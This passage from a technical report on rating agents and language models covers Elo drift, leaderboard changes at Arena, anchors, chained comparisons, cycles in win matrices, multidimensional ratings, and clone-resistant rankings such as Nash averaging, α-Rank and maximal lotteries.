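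CCRL also rates engines separately at different speeds of play. Stockfish 17.1 has almost 3800 on the blitz list and 3600 on the slower one, and De Billoëz concluded that one of them must be wrong. Kominek answers that the lists are two pools with no games between them, so the 200-point difference has no meaning. Kominek adds that inflation doesn't apply to lists that fit all their games together. That is right about the nine-player example, because newcomers can't leave points behind in a batch fit. But ratings can still change when the list-makers change the model, as happened at CCRL, or when the mix of games changes.

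### Chatbot leaderboards

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a website where people put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into a Bradley–Terry ranking. The zero point is also a convention here. FastChat, the code Arena used in its early years, fixed one open model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, at 1114 and placed all the others relative to it. The drawback of a single old anchor is that new models are rarely or never compared with it directly, so their scores depend on a chain of other models in between.

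LMArena has since published a replacement for that code, Arena-Rank, which reweights the votes to rate models with few battles fairly. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the rules for the leaderboard. A public model needs at least 1,000 votes before it is listed. Arena shows new and leading models more often than others, and the reweighting is supposed to keep this from biasing the scores. Arena can also retire a model from battles, for example when its maker releases a newer version.

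*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere, found that Arena had retired many models without telling their makers, and concluded that this made the rankings less reliable. Arena disputed several of the paper's claims, including open models' share of the leaderboard, which the paper puts at 8.8% and Arena at 40.9%. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, retiring a model would only make the other scores less precise. In practice, a model does better against some opponents than its score predicts and worse against others, so removing a few opponents can move its score.

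In a contest with human judges, the judges and the questions change too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records several changes that could move the score of an unchanged model:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Filter removes votes from users with abnormal voting patterns; models tested anonymously before release get a "preliminary" tag |
| January 2026 | New data pipeline applies the vote filters more consistently |
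| May 2026 | Votes from ordinary chats that Arena turned into battles start to count |
| July 2026 | Four leaderboards score Claude Fable 5 only on votes from 1 July onwards |

The May change was the largest qualitative change. Since March, Arena had turned 10% of its one-model chats into battles, which involve longer and harder requests, with more coding. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias so that neither would count as skill. It can't correct for the harder requests in the same way, because they are a different test. Anyone comparing a model's score in 2025 with its score in late 2026 should rerun one version of the code on both sets of votes, as far as Arena has released them.

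Arena also reports a rank spread beside each rank, from the best to the worst position that the confidence intervals allow. The spread accounts for random variation in the votes but not for changes in the pool or the pipeline.

### Anchors and perfect play

An anchor is an unchanging opponent whose rating the evaluator fixes. Suppose the nine-player club had also owned a frozen program whose true strength and fixed rating were both 1500. After the ten newcomers, the players' ratings average 1611, so their expected score against the program is 65%, but they actually score 50%. With a K of 20, the players lose an average of about 3 points per game against the program, and if they play it often enough, their ratings return to 1500.

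Using a single anchor is risky because an agent may happen to do well or badly against that program. In the four-strategy example from the start of this report, an evaluator who used S as the only anchor would put R 382 points above it and P 382 points below. Miguel, a contributor to the CCRL thread, proposed fixing the average rating of about 16 engines that have played many games and cover a wide range of strengths. Another suggestion was to set the best engine's rating to zero, which is much worse because every rating changes whenever a new engine takes the lead.

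Anchors also become less useful as agents improve. An agent rated 800 points above an anchor should score 99% against it, and such a game gives about a twenty-fifth as much information as an even game. Software anchors may also change or become unavailable. A time-limited chess engine gets stronger on a faster computer, and a company can switch off an old language model that it hosts, though anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model.

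In a few games, the evaluator can use perfect play as the zero point of the rating scale. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) did this with Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions of them during training. Each pair of versions for the same board size then played 1,024 games, which gave the differences between their ratings. Finally, Jones played the top versions against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and set MoHex's rating at zero, which the best versions matched.

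On this scale, a rating of −50 always means nearly perfect play, regardless of the year or the other players in the pool. Jones also used the scale to compare board sizes and found that the gap between random and perfect play grew by about 500 points with each step up in size. The method requires a perfect player, and MoHex plays perfectly only up to 9×9. No perfect player is known for chess or no-limit poker. One is known for checkers, but perfect play there ends in a draw, so an agent that has only learned to draw will look close to perfect even if it rarely beats weaker opponents.

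### Linking through shared opponents

An evaluator can compare two agents that have never played each other by using their results against a shared opponent. If A scores 60% against B, and B scores 60% against C, then A should be rated 141 points above C and score 69% against it. Agents from different years almost always need to be compared this way, because the newest would beat the oldest in nearly every game.

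Error builds up along the chain. A match of 400 games between equal players, with no draws, has a standard error of about 17 points. If the errors are independent, a chain of four such matches has a standard error of 35 points and a chain of nine has 52. Consistent biases grow faster. If tuning each new version against its predecessor inflates its measured gain by 10 points, nine links overstate the progress by 90 points.

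Kominek gives an example in which the bias was much larger than the statistical error. Several versions of Stockfish played at many settings for the number of positions examined per move. Up to 262,144 positions, all the versions played one another. Above that, each version played only itself at other settings. The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11, which judged positions by handwritten rules, climbed past 4000, while those of versions 12 to 15.1, which use a neural network, levelled off at around 3600. Yet Kominek has no doubt that version 15.1 would beat version 10 easily at equal settings.

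The old versions kept beating slightly weaker copies of themselves, and each win added to their chained ratings. The newer versions could always draw some of the openings, so the rating gaps between them stayed small. Kominek later played Stockfish 11 directly against Stockfish 10 for 648 games at the highest setting. Version 11 scored 55.6%, although the chained ratings had put version 10 ahead. Kominek concluded that each version should be connected to as many others as possible, above and below. An evaluator should keep several old agents in the pool, play each new agent against all that are close enough to be informative, and directly test a few pairs that are far apart in the chain.

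### Ratings for players who change

People improve and decline, so a single Bradley–Terry rating doesn't describe them well. Whole-history rating, which Rémi Coulom published in 2008, lets each player's rating change over time. It assumes that ratings change randomly, typically by more over longer periods, and that the Bradley–Terry formula gives each player's chance of winning a game from the ratings on that day. It then finds the ratings for all players and dates together that best fit these assumptions and the game results.

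TrueSkill Through Time, from researchers at Microsoft, applies the same idea to TrueSkill, the company's rating system for online games. TrueSkill keeps an average and an uncertainty for each player and updates them only forwards, game by game. TrueSkill Through Time also passes information backwards, and repeats both passes until the estimates settle. If a player loses in 2020 to an unknown newcomer who turns out a year later to be a champion, the ordinary update has already lowered the loser's rating, but both whole-history methods revise the 2020 rating upwards.

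The methods handle entry ratings and improving juniors much better than the Elo update does, but they can't hold the scale fixed over time. Suppose two people are equal in 2020, and by 2025 one scores 64% against the other, a gap of 100 points. The results would be the same whether one had gained 100 points or the other had lost 100. Because the methods assume small changes are more likely than large ones, they estimate that one gained 50 points and the other lost 50. If everyone in a pool improves at the same rate, the estimated ratings don't change at all. Adding frozen programs helps, because the evaluator can require their ratings to stay constant.

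A sudden jump in skill breaks the assumption that skill changes gradually. A contestant who starts using a strong AI tool, or an AI agent that gets a new model, is better treated as a new player from that day. Old ratings also keep changing as new games arrive, which would be awkward for a federation that awards titles based on them.

### Judging the moves

In chess, evaluators can avoid relying on opponents' ratings by measuring the quality of the moves. They run a strong engine over every position, compare the value of the player's move with that of the best move, and average the loss, usually in hundredths of a pawn. The same engine with the same settings can assess games from 1975 and 2026, so players who never met can be compared on the same scale.

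Ken Regan, a computer scientist interviewed about FIDE's rating correction in *Changes in FIDE Chess Ratings in 2024* (Krunic, 2024), has developed a more refined method. It uses a chess engine's values for the available moves to estimate how strongly a player favours better ones, then converts that estimate into a rating by comparison with games between people of known rating. The comparison games need to come from a fixed date, or drift in those people's ratings will carry over into the results.

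A player's average loss per move, as judged by an engine, depends on the positions as well as the player. Suppose someone loses 10 hundredths of a pawn per move in quiet positions and 40 in complicated ones. Their average is 16 in a season where 80% of the positions are quiet, but 25 against opponents who complicate the game so that only half are quiet, with no change in skill. An agent also gets no credit for a slightly inferior move that sets a trap this opponent will fall into, although such moves win games. And the engine has to be clearly stronger than the player, so today's best engine can't be used to judge its equals.

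Move quality works best where exact solutions exist, as in the solved card games of *GENSTRAT*. But the strongest models already play those games almost perfectly, so the measure has little room to show improvement. Markets and security contests have no engine to judge the moves.

### Continuous re-rating

New language models come out so often that evaluators can't rerun a full tournament for each one. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Game Arena platform deals with this. By November 2026 the platform had rated 39 models on ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a word-association game.

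A scheduling program decides which pairs of AI models still need matches. About every four minutes, it fits a Bradley–Terry model for each game and estimates the confidence with which it can tell which model in a pair is stronger. Up to 95% confidence, the pair keeps its full quota, which in most games is 20 matches in each playing order. Above 95%, the quota shrinks, reaching 78% of its original size at 98% confidence, 49% at 99% and zero at 100%. Closely matched pairs therefore get most of the matches. If later results reduce the confidence, the program starts scheduling matches for the pair again.

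| | Full quota for every pair | With the scheduler | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches, all 39 models | 384,200 | 147,015 | 61.7% |
| Cost, all 39 models | $3.81 million | $1.44 million | 62.2% |
| Matches to add 16 new models | 223,160 | 81,636 | 63.4% |
| Cost to add 16 new models | $1.81 million | $0.64 million | 64.6% |

The scheduler counted each match in the two team games four times, so it stopped too early in those games. In the other eight games, where it counted correctly, it saved 61.9% of matches. Poker accounted for 72.5% of the spending because each match lasts 100 hands.

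Plomecka and colleagues couldn't afford a full tournament to check the rankings, so they replayed the scheduler on an earlier chess event in which 18 models had played 6,120 games. The scheduler used 1,462 of those games and found the same top five as the full event in every trial. Spreading 1,462 games evenly found the same top five in only 54.5% of trials.

The leaderboard combines the ten games into one Bradley–Terry fit, with equal total weight for each. Its designers first set the rating of the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to zero. Then they improved the software that connects some models to the games, and Sonnet 4.5's rating rose by 95 points. By November the weakest model was GPT-6 Luna. Setting Luna to zero would have lowered every rating by 78 points. Instead, they kept the average rating constant for 15 models that hadn't changed since the first release, and treated each model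 with new software as a new entrant.

Even so, GPT-5.5, one of the 15, fell from 310.6 to 283.6. The confidence intervals for the two ratings are far apart, so luck in the games doesn't explain the drop. GPT-5.6 Sol fell by 21.5 points and GPT-5.4 mini rose by 19.2. Individual ratings can move even when the average is fixed, and here the stronger models mostly fell while the weaker ones mostly rose.

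A likely reason is how the scheduler allocates matches. Suppose one model scores 91% against another at checkers and 50% at bargaining. With 40 matches of each, its overall score is 70.5%, a lead of 151 points. If the scheduler stops checkers after 4 matches because the result is clear, but still plays 40 of bargaining, the overall score is 54%, a lead of only 26 points. Weighting the games equally reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, since the scheduler can still shift matches from lopsided pairs to close ones within each game. When Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing the three top models and adding them back one at a time, each ended 61 to 71 points below its published rating. The published confidence intervals for these models extend only about 7 or 8 points either side.

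Only 2 of the 105 pairs among the 15 unchanged models switched order. This kind of list is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring the gaps between them, and a 27-point fall doesn't show that a model got worse. Testing an agent against a fixed set of opponents in fixed proportions is a safer way to find out whether it has improved since last year. The fit also assumes that a single number can describe each model's strength, which fails when agents beat each other in a cycle.

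## Detecting cycles in who beats whom

A rating list describes each agent's strength with one number. One number was not enough in the four-strategy example, where the fitted ratings put R, P and S level and G 35 points above them. The ratings therefore predicted that R would beat S 50% of the time, instead of 90%.

This happens because the fit uses only each agent's total score. In 2018 Balduzzi and colleagues proved that, with equal numbers of games, Elo ratings make every agent's predicted total equal its actual total. R scores 10%, 90% and 45% against the other three strategies, a total of 145%. P and S have the same total, so all three get the same rating. The ratings therefore don't help someone about to play S choose between R, which wins 90% of the time, and P, which wins 10%.

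Cycles also make the ratings depend on the schedule. Suppose the only matches are G against R, R against S, and S against P. If R's rating is zero, G gets 35, S gets −382 and P gets −763. If P plays R instead of S, it wins 90% of those games, so its rating becomes 382 and it moves from last place to first, although no strategy has changed.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that whenever one number per player can't reproduce the true win rates exactly, at least two match schedules lead to different final ratings. They also proved that any single schedule linking all the players has only one set of final ratings. The ratings therefore settle as usual, and a reader can't detect the cycle from the list of ratings.

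### Splitting the payoff matrix

Results are transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Balduzzi and colleagues split a payoff matrix into a transitive part and a cyclic remainder. Ratings can describe only the transitive part.

The evaluator starts by converting each win probability p into log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Multiplying the base-10 logarithm by 400 gives the answer in Elo points, so 90% becomes 382 and 55% becomes 35. Each entry is now the rating gap that would explain that one result. The agent's rating is the average of its row, counting zero for its games against itself:

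| | R | P | S | G | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 0 | −382 | +382 | −35 | −9 |
| **P** | +382 | 0 | −382 | −35 | −9 |
| **S** | −382 | +382 | 0 | −35 | −9 |
| **G** | +35 | +35 | +35 | 0 | +26 |

The transitive part of an entry is the difference between the two row averages, and the remainder is the rest of the entry. For G against R, the averages differ by 35 points, which is the whole entry, so the remainder is zero. For R against S, the averages are equal, so the remainder is the full 382 points. The split puts all of G's advantage in the transitive part and the whole cycle of R, P and S in the remainder.

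The squared entries of the two parts add up to the sum of the squared entries in the original matrix, so an evaluator can calculate how much of the matrix the ratings capture. Here the transitive part accounts for only 0.8% of the total. This share depends on the pool of strategies as well as the game, and removing S raises it to 67% for the remaining three strategies.

A quick test for any three agents is to add the Elo gaps implied by the win rates of A over B, B over C, and C over A. Elo ratings can reproduce a payoff matrix exactly only if this sum is zero for every three agents. For R over S, S over P, and P over R, the sum is 1,145 points.

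### Ratings with more than one number

Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, keeps the ordinary rating r and gives each agent a pair of extra numbers, a and b. The predicted gap between agents i and j is

gap = r_i − r_j + (a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j)

and the usual Elo formula turns the gap into a win probability. The term in brackets changes sign when the two agents swap places, as it should, because one side's advantage is the other's disadvantage.

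In the example, the extra numbers can be R (21, 0), S (−10.5, 18.2), P (−10.5, −18.2) and G (0, 0). For R against S, the bracket is 21 × 18.2 − 0 × (−10.5), or 382, so the formula now predicts 90%. On a graph, R, S and P form a triangle, and each beats the next one counterclockwise. G is in the middle and has no especially good or bad opponents, so its predicted results depend only on the ratings.

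Two extra numbers per agent, in addition to its rating, can describe one circular pattern. If there are several patterns, the evaluator can add more pairs of numbers. With 100 agents, ratings plus one pair per agent take 300 numbers, while a separate win rate for every pairing takes 4,950.

Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on eight Go programs, seven of them versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Three of the programs formed a cycle:

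| | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network against AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The value network estimates who is winning, the policy network suggests moves, and Zen is a separate program. Elo's predicted favourite was wrong in two of the three pairings. But multidimensional Elo has two extra numbers per program, so it will nearly always fit a given table better, and a better fit alone doesn't prove that it would predict new results. It also doesn't determine which agent in a cycle is best. Balduzzi and colleagues propose a separate method for that, Nash averaging, which the next section covers.

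### The spinning top

Researchers disagree about how often real games contain cycles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy share a shape, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies that beat each other in cycles. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to almost everything, since doing so takes deliberate effort. The middle is wide because it contains many styles that counter one another. Near the top, styles matter less, and the shape narrows to a point.

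Czarnecki and colleagues prove that long cycles must exist in games where the players can make many moves before the result is decided, which is true of most games. A strategy can use its early moves as a code to identify itself, read the opponent's code, and then win or lose on purpose according to a list agreed in advance. The list can contain any pattern of wins, including a cycle. By this argument, noughts and crosses has a cycle of at least 47 strategies and Go has one of at least 2^1000. Nobody plays like this, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge, so the proof doesn't show how often ordinary agents form cycles.

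Their experiments are more relevant. For each game they collected about 1,000 agents, mostly search programs at many strengths, including some that tried to lose. They measured the width of the top with Nash clustering, which finds the equilibrium of the payoff matrix, puts the agents that the equilibrium uses into one cluster, removes them, and repeats with the rest. In the four-strategy example, the equilibrium uses only G, so G forms the top cluster alone. With G removed, the equilibrium is an even mix of R, P and S, so they form the second cluster.

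All nine real games had the spinning-top shape, with the largest clusters at middling strength. In Colonel Blotto, by contrast, the clusters kept growing towards the top, because a strong player has to mix more and more ways of dividing the forces. One weakness of the method is that cluster sizes depend partly on how many agents the researchers sampled at each strength. They tried to spread the agents evenly but couldn't guarantee it.

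### Cycles in human chess

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in over one billion human games from two chess websites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They found the largest clusters, and the most three-way cycles, at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 in every year they examined. Most players are rated in this range, and many complain of getting stuck there. The researchers suggest that cycles may be one reason, since a player at this level has to learn to beat many different styles to improve.

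This evidence is weaker than the number of games suggests. The study treats each range of ratings as one strategy, so a cycle means that players in one range beat, on average, players in a second, who beat players in a third, who beat players in the first. Players in neighbouring ranges are nearly equal in strength, so luck can decide which range comes out ahead, and the study counts even a 50.1% score as a win. Averaging over everyone in a range also blurs the individual styles that the theory is about.

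The researchers also used the Elo formula's predictions to fill gaps where players from two rating ranges never met, and those predictions can't produce a cycle. Gaps are most common at the extremes of the scale, where players are scarce, so the method removes cycles there and leaves them in the crowded middle. This could produce at least some of the spinning-top shape. Finding the same peak every year doesn't rule this out, because the middle of the scale is crowded every year.

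### Transitive but not additive

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, argue that cycles are not the main reason Elo fails. Besides transitivity, Elo requires rating gaps to be additive, so if A is 100 points better than B, and B is 100 points better than C, A must be 200 points better than C. Real results can break this rule without any cycle.

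Suppose X beats both Y and Z 55% of the time, and Y beats Z 95% of the time. X beats everyone, so there is no cycle and X is the natural choice for first place. But X's two scores add up to 110%, while Y's add up to 45% + 95% = 140%. The fitted ratings put Y 77 points above X and predict X will score only 39% against Y.

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) explain in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* when Elo can rank players in the wrong order. If all players meet equally often, Elo ranks them by average win rate. That order is right if a better player does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. This condition fails if, for example, X beats Y but does much worse than Y against Z.

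The loop test gives 512 points for X, Y and Z, even though they form no cycle. A large "cyclic remainder" therefore shows that one number per agent doesn't fit the win rates, but an evaluator still has to check those win rates for cycles.

Bertrand and colleagues replace the single rating with two scores, strength and consistency. The predicted gap between two agents is the difference in their strengths multiplied by both of their consistencies. X, Y and Z fit exactly with strengths of 512, 256 and 0 and consistencies of 0.068, 2 and 1. X has the highest strength but a very low consistency, because it is only a slight favourite against both Y and Z. If every agent's consistency is positive, the results are transitive and strength gives the ranking. The method can also describe a cycle, but only if some consistencies are negative, and then the strengths no longer rank the agents.

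They applied the method to 4.7 million games between strong players on Lichess and 1.7 million professional StarCraft games. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, every consistency score was positive. They also describe StarCraft as transitive, though its results were less clear-cut, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

These findings are consistent with the chess study of 1300 to 1700 players. In the Lichess games, one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200, near the top of the scale, where the spinning-top hypothesis also predicts few cycles. The method also looks only at the largest pattern in the data, so it could miss smaller cycles. When a rating fits strong agents poorly, the most likely cause is that the game is transitive but not additive, and a more flexible rating can fix that while still ranking the agents. Real cycles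 are more plausible in weaker or more varied pools.

### Checking whether one rating is enough

A direct check is to hide some results, fit the ratings to the rest and see how well they predict the hidden ones. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the pairings in each payoff matrix. Hiding whole pairings matters because a model fitted to half of the games between two agents can predict the other half without learning anything about styles.

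In the four-strategy example, suppose the evaluator hides the result of R against S. The other results show P beating R and S beating P, so the fitted ratings place S far above R. They predict that R will score 15% against S, which is further from the true figure of 90% than a guess of 50% would be.

The evaluator then repeats the test with a more flexible method, such as multidimensional Elo, and compares the errors. Across the payoff matrices from the spinning-top paper, Bertrand's two scores predicted hidden results better on average than multidimensional Elo, with fewer numbers per agent. The gains over ordinary Elo were largest in games known for cycles, such as Colonel Blotto. But in two purely random games, the methods with more numbers predicted worse because they fitted the noise. They also predicted worse in Connect Four and in one version of the board game Quoridor, and the researchers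 couldn't explain why.

Luck alone produces many three-way cycles in a payoff matrix. If three agents are equally strong, the result of each pairing is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible outcomes form a cycle. Ten equal agents contain 120 groups of three, so an evaluator should expect about 30 cycles from luck. A cycle deserves attention only if all three win rates are clearly above 50%, which means about 66% or more with 40 games per pair and about 55% or more with 400.

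Another check compares an agent's actual and predicted win rates against stronger, similar and weaker opponents. He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SOCIALGYM*, did this for ten language models playing 18 competitive games, including Coup, Werewolves and bargaining. They fitted one overall rating per model, from about 3,700 comparisons each, and grouped each model's opponents by whether they were rated more than 30 points higher, within 30 points, or more than 30 points lower. In 21 of the 25 groups, the model's win rate was within 2 percentage points of the prediction. The largest misses were about 4 points. For example, GPT-4o won 38% of 405 comparisons against its one stronger opponent, GPT-5-mini, where its rating predicted 42%. A miss of that size could easily be luck with so few comparisons.

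They also refitted each model's rating three times, using only its results against the top three models, the middle four or the bottom three. The ratings moved by 8 points on average, while the gap between the first and last models was 200 points. A new model's rating would therefore depend little on whether it met strong or weak opponents.

The fit itself produces some of this agreement, because it makes each model's predicted total almost equal to its actual total. GPT-5-mini was the highest-rated model by more than 30 points, so all its opponents were in the weaker group, and the 68% predicted for it was nearly certain to match the actual result.

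The check can also miss a cycle completely. In the four-strategy example, P and S are similar in strength to R. R scores 10% against P and 90% against S, which averages to the 50% that the ratings predict. Against G, which is 35 points stronger, R scores the predicted 45%. R therefore passes the check, although the predictions for P and S are each off by 40 percentage points. Grouping opponents by strength reveals agents that do unusually well against strong or weak opponents, but finding cycles among equals requires comparing the predicted and actual scores for each pairing.

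Pooling games can hide differences in the same way. In the results of He and colleagues, Gemma3-4B came seventh of ten overall but third in the four bluffing games, while the much larger Gemma3-27B came last in those games. Qwen3-1.7B, last overall, came first in three individual games. The ranking on the two economic games was almost unrelated to the overall ranking. Luck explains only part of that difference, although two random halves of the economic results agreed only moderately with each other. The single rating predicted a model's win rate across this mixture of games well, but it would be a poor guide to how the model does in any one of them.

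### When a single number will do

A single rating per agent almost never describes who beats whom exactly. Tang and colleagues tested the single-rating model on eight sets of real results, covering chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Renju (a five-in-a-row board game), the card game Hearthstone and votes on Chatbot Arena. They fitted ratings to half of the games, then tested whether those ratings added anything to a fresh fit on the other half. The ratings should add nothing if the model is true, but the researchers rejected the model on all eight sets.

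With enough data, however, a test like this can detect errors too small to matter. It is more useful to compare how well each method predicts the next game. On seven of the eight sets, the best predictor was a system with one strength number per player: Elo, Glicko (which also tracks how uncertain each rating is) or TrueSkill. Multidimensional Elo and a plain record of each pair's past results usually did worse.

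Tang and colleagues explain this with a trade-off. A method's prediction error is the error it would make even with the best possible settings, plus the error from having to learn those settings from the games. Multidimensional Elo has less of the first kind of error, but it has more numbers to learn. The tennis data had about 52 games per player, which is too few to learn several numbers well. Elo's learning error per game shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of games per player, even when players' strengths change or the one-number model is wrong. In simulations, the richer methods predicted better than Elo only once players had enough games, and multidimensional Elo got much worse when strengths changed over time.

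Hearthstone was the exception among the eight. Its "players" were 27 types of card deck with about 4,600 games each. Decks have strong and weak match-ups by design, and with that much data multidimensional Elo predicted best. Chatbot Arena had more data, about 23,000 votes per model, but all the methods made nearly identical errors there. A single score is therefore good enough for predicting the next vote on a chatbot leaderboard, though it can still put two models with close scores in the wrong order.

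A single number is usually adequate when an evaluator wants to predict average results, the agent will keep facing a similar mix of opponents, and richer methods don't predict held-out pairings any better. It is inadequate when someone can choose the match-up. A player who knows the opponent uses S needs to know that R beats it, and an attacker who can study an agent will look for its worst match-up. A single number is also inadequate when a developer picks which old versions a new agent should train against, since an agent can go round a cycle of its past versions without getting better. In all these cases the evaluator needs the payoff matrix, with the number of games behind each entry. Publishing it takes little extra work, because fitting the ratings already required the results.

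## Ranking agents when opponents can be added or copied

An evaluator who has the payoff matrix still has to turn it into a ranking, and with the usual methods the ranking depends on which agents have entered. Against an even pool of R, P and S from the four-strategy example, G scores 55% and R scores 50%. If someone enters a second copy of S, R plays half its games against an opponent it beats 90% of the time, so its score rises to (50% + 10% + 90% + 90%) / 4 = 60%. G still scores 55% and drops to second place, even though no new strategy has entered.

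This is the clone problem, and fitted ratings have it too. When R, P, S and G play one another equally often, G is rated 35 points above R. Adding a second copy of S puts R about 21 points above G. Developers often create clones unintentionally by entering several versions of one program, but a developer who wanted R to win could also enter extra copies of S on purpose.

Adding copies of an agent can make predictions less accurate even when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each agent, the fitted ratings predict that A will beat C 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%. The ratings reproduce each agent's total score, and ten of A's eleven opponents are now B, so A's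 result against C has little effect on them. Multidimensional Elo has the same weakness.

If half the players in next month's tournament will use S, then R's 60% is the right forecast and an evaluator should leave the copies in. Copies are a problem when their number reflects only who happened to submit what.

### Nash averaging

In 2018 Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a way to rate agents that isn't affected by adding copies. It starts from the table of log-odds used to split results into a transitive and a cyclic part. In this table, a 90% win rate is 382 Elo points and a 55% win rate is 35. The method then takes three steps.

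1. Imagine a game between two evaluators. Each picks an agent from the pool, or a mixture of agents, and wins the number of points in the table for that pairing.
2. Find the mixture that is a Nash equilibrium of this game. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly (the maximum-entropy equilibrium). There is always exactly one.
3. Rate each agent by its average number of points against that mixture. This is its Nash average.

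With only R, P and S in the pool, the equilibrium gives each a weight of one third, and every agent averages zero. If a second copy of S enters, the two copies can divide S's third between them in any way, and the most even division gives each one sixth. R still loses 382 points a third of the time and wins 382 points a third of the time, so its rating doesn't change:

| | Plain average, one S | Plain average, two S | Nash average, one S | Nash average, two S |
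|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 0 | +95 | 0 | 0 |
| **P** | 0 | −95 | 0 | 0 |
| **S** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If G joins the pool, the Nash equilibrium puts all its weight on G, because G beats each of the others. G's Nash average is then zero and the other three each have −35, however many copies of S there are.

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that this works for any payoff matrix. They also showed that when results are purely cyclic, the method gives all agents equal weight and they tie. At the other extreme, when results fit ordinary ratings exactly, the top-rated agent gets all the weight, so every other agent's rating is its result against that one.

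The example with G also shows a drawback. G beats the others only 55% of the time, yet once it enters, the results among R, P and S no longer affect the ratings, even if an evaluator has run thousands of those games.

This gets worse when researchers use the method to rate agents on a set of tasks. One imaginary evaluator then picks agents, and the other picks the tasks on which those agents do worst. Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight game-playing programs and 54 Atari video games. Only four games received any weight, and four programs tied for first. When they added the scores of a human player and of a program that moves at random, four games again received weight, but only one was the same as before, and the human replaced one of the programs in the tie. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, the method put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task where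 GPT-4 didn't come first. GPT-4 therefore tied with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Small changes in the results can also change the ratings a lot. In an example adapted from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost equal. If A wins 49.9% of its games against C, the three form a cycle and all have a Nash average of zero. If A wins 50.1%, it beats both of the others and gets all the weight in the Nash equilibrium. C's rating hardly moves, but B's drops by about 260 points, which puts B far below C even though B beats C 82% of the time. An evaluator could not realistically run enough games to tell the two cases apart.

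Balduzzi and colleagues proved a weaker kind of stability, in which an unbeatable mixture stays almost unbeatable after a small change in the data. They also acknowledged that the method is adversarial and takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to weight the tasks differently.

### α-Rank

α-Rank, which Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2019, rates strategies by how a population of players would move between them. Picture a large population in which everyone uses the same strategy. Now and then one player tries another strategy, chosen at random. If the new strategy beats the old one, everyone switches to it, and if it loses, it dies out. A strategy's rating is the share of time the population spends on it in the long run. (The α sets how strongly players favour the better strategy, and this description assumes that α is very large.)

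With only R, P and S in the pool, the population cycles through them and spends a third of its time on each. Once G is added, the population eventually reaches G and never leaves, so G's rating is 100%.

Copying an agent can change the method's ranking. Suppose the pool is R, P and two copies of S. A population using R leaves when someone tries P, one of the three alternatives, while a population using P leaves when someone tries either copy of S, two of the three. It therefore stays on P half as long as on R. The shares become 40% for R, 20% for P and 20% for each copy of S, whereas R and P would tie without the extra copy.

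α-Rank gives a single ranking for any finite game, including many-player and non-zero-sum games, which may have many equilibria and no obvious way to choose among them. But when α is very large, only the direction of each result matters, so a win rate of 51% has the same effect as one of 90%. α-Rank also needs a result for every combination of strategies. Lanctot and colleagues had records of 52,958 people playing Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, and a full table for them would have about 10^33 entries.

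### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists encountered the clone problem long before AI evaluators did, because a party can change the result of some elections by running two similar candidates. One of their solutions is the maximal lottery, which dates from the 1960s. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang et al., 2026) describes it for language models. For each pair of models, the evaluator subtracts the second model's share of the votes from the first's, and then solves the same kind of game as in Nash averaging. The solution gives each model a probability, and a model drawn with those probabilities wins at least half the votes on average against any opponent or mixture of opponents.

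A maximal lottery always exists, and a model that beats every other model gets a probability of 100%. If copies of a model are added, they share its probability and the other models' probabilities don't change. If a lottery is maximal for two separate groups of voters, it is also maximal for the two groups together. A computer can find a maximal lottery quickly by linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under constraints.

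The weakness is again sensitivity, as an example from Khalaf and colleagues illustrates. English-speaking voters prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and prefer model 2 to model 3. Spanish-speaking voters prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Every preference is 80% to 20%. For a few mixtures of voters, the maximal lottery is:

| Share of English-speaking voters | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
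| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 45.5% | 9.1% | 45.5% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When the English share goes from 49% to 51%, model 3 goes from joint first to nothing.

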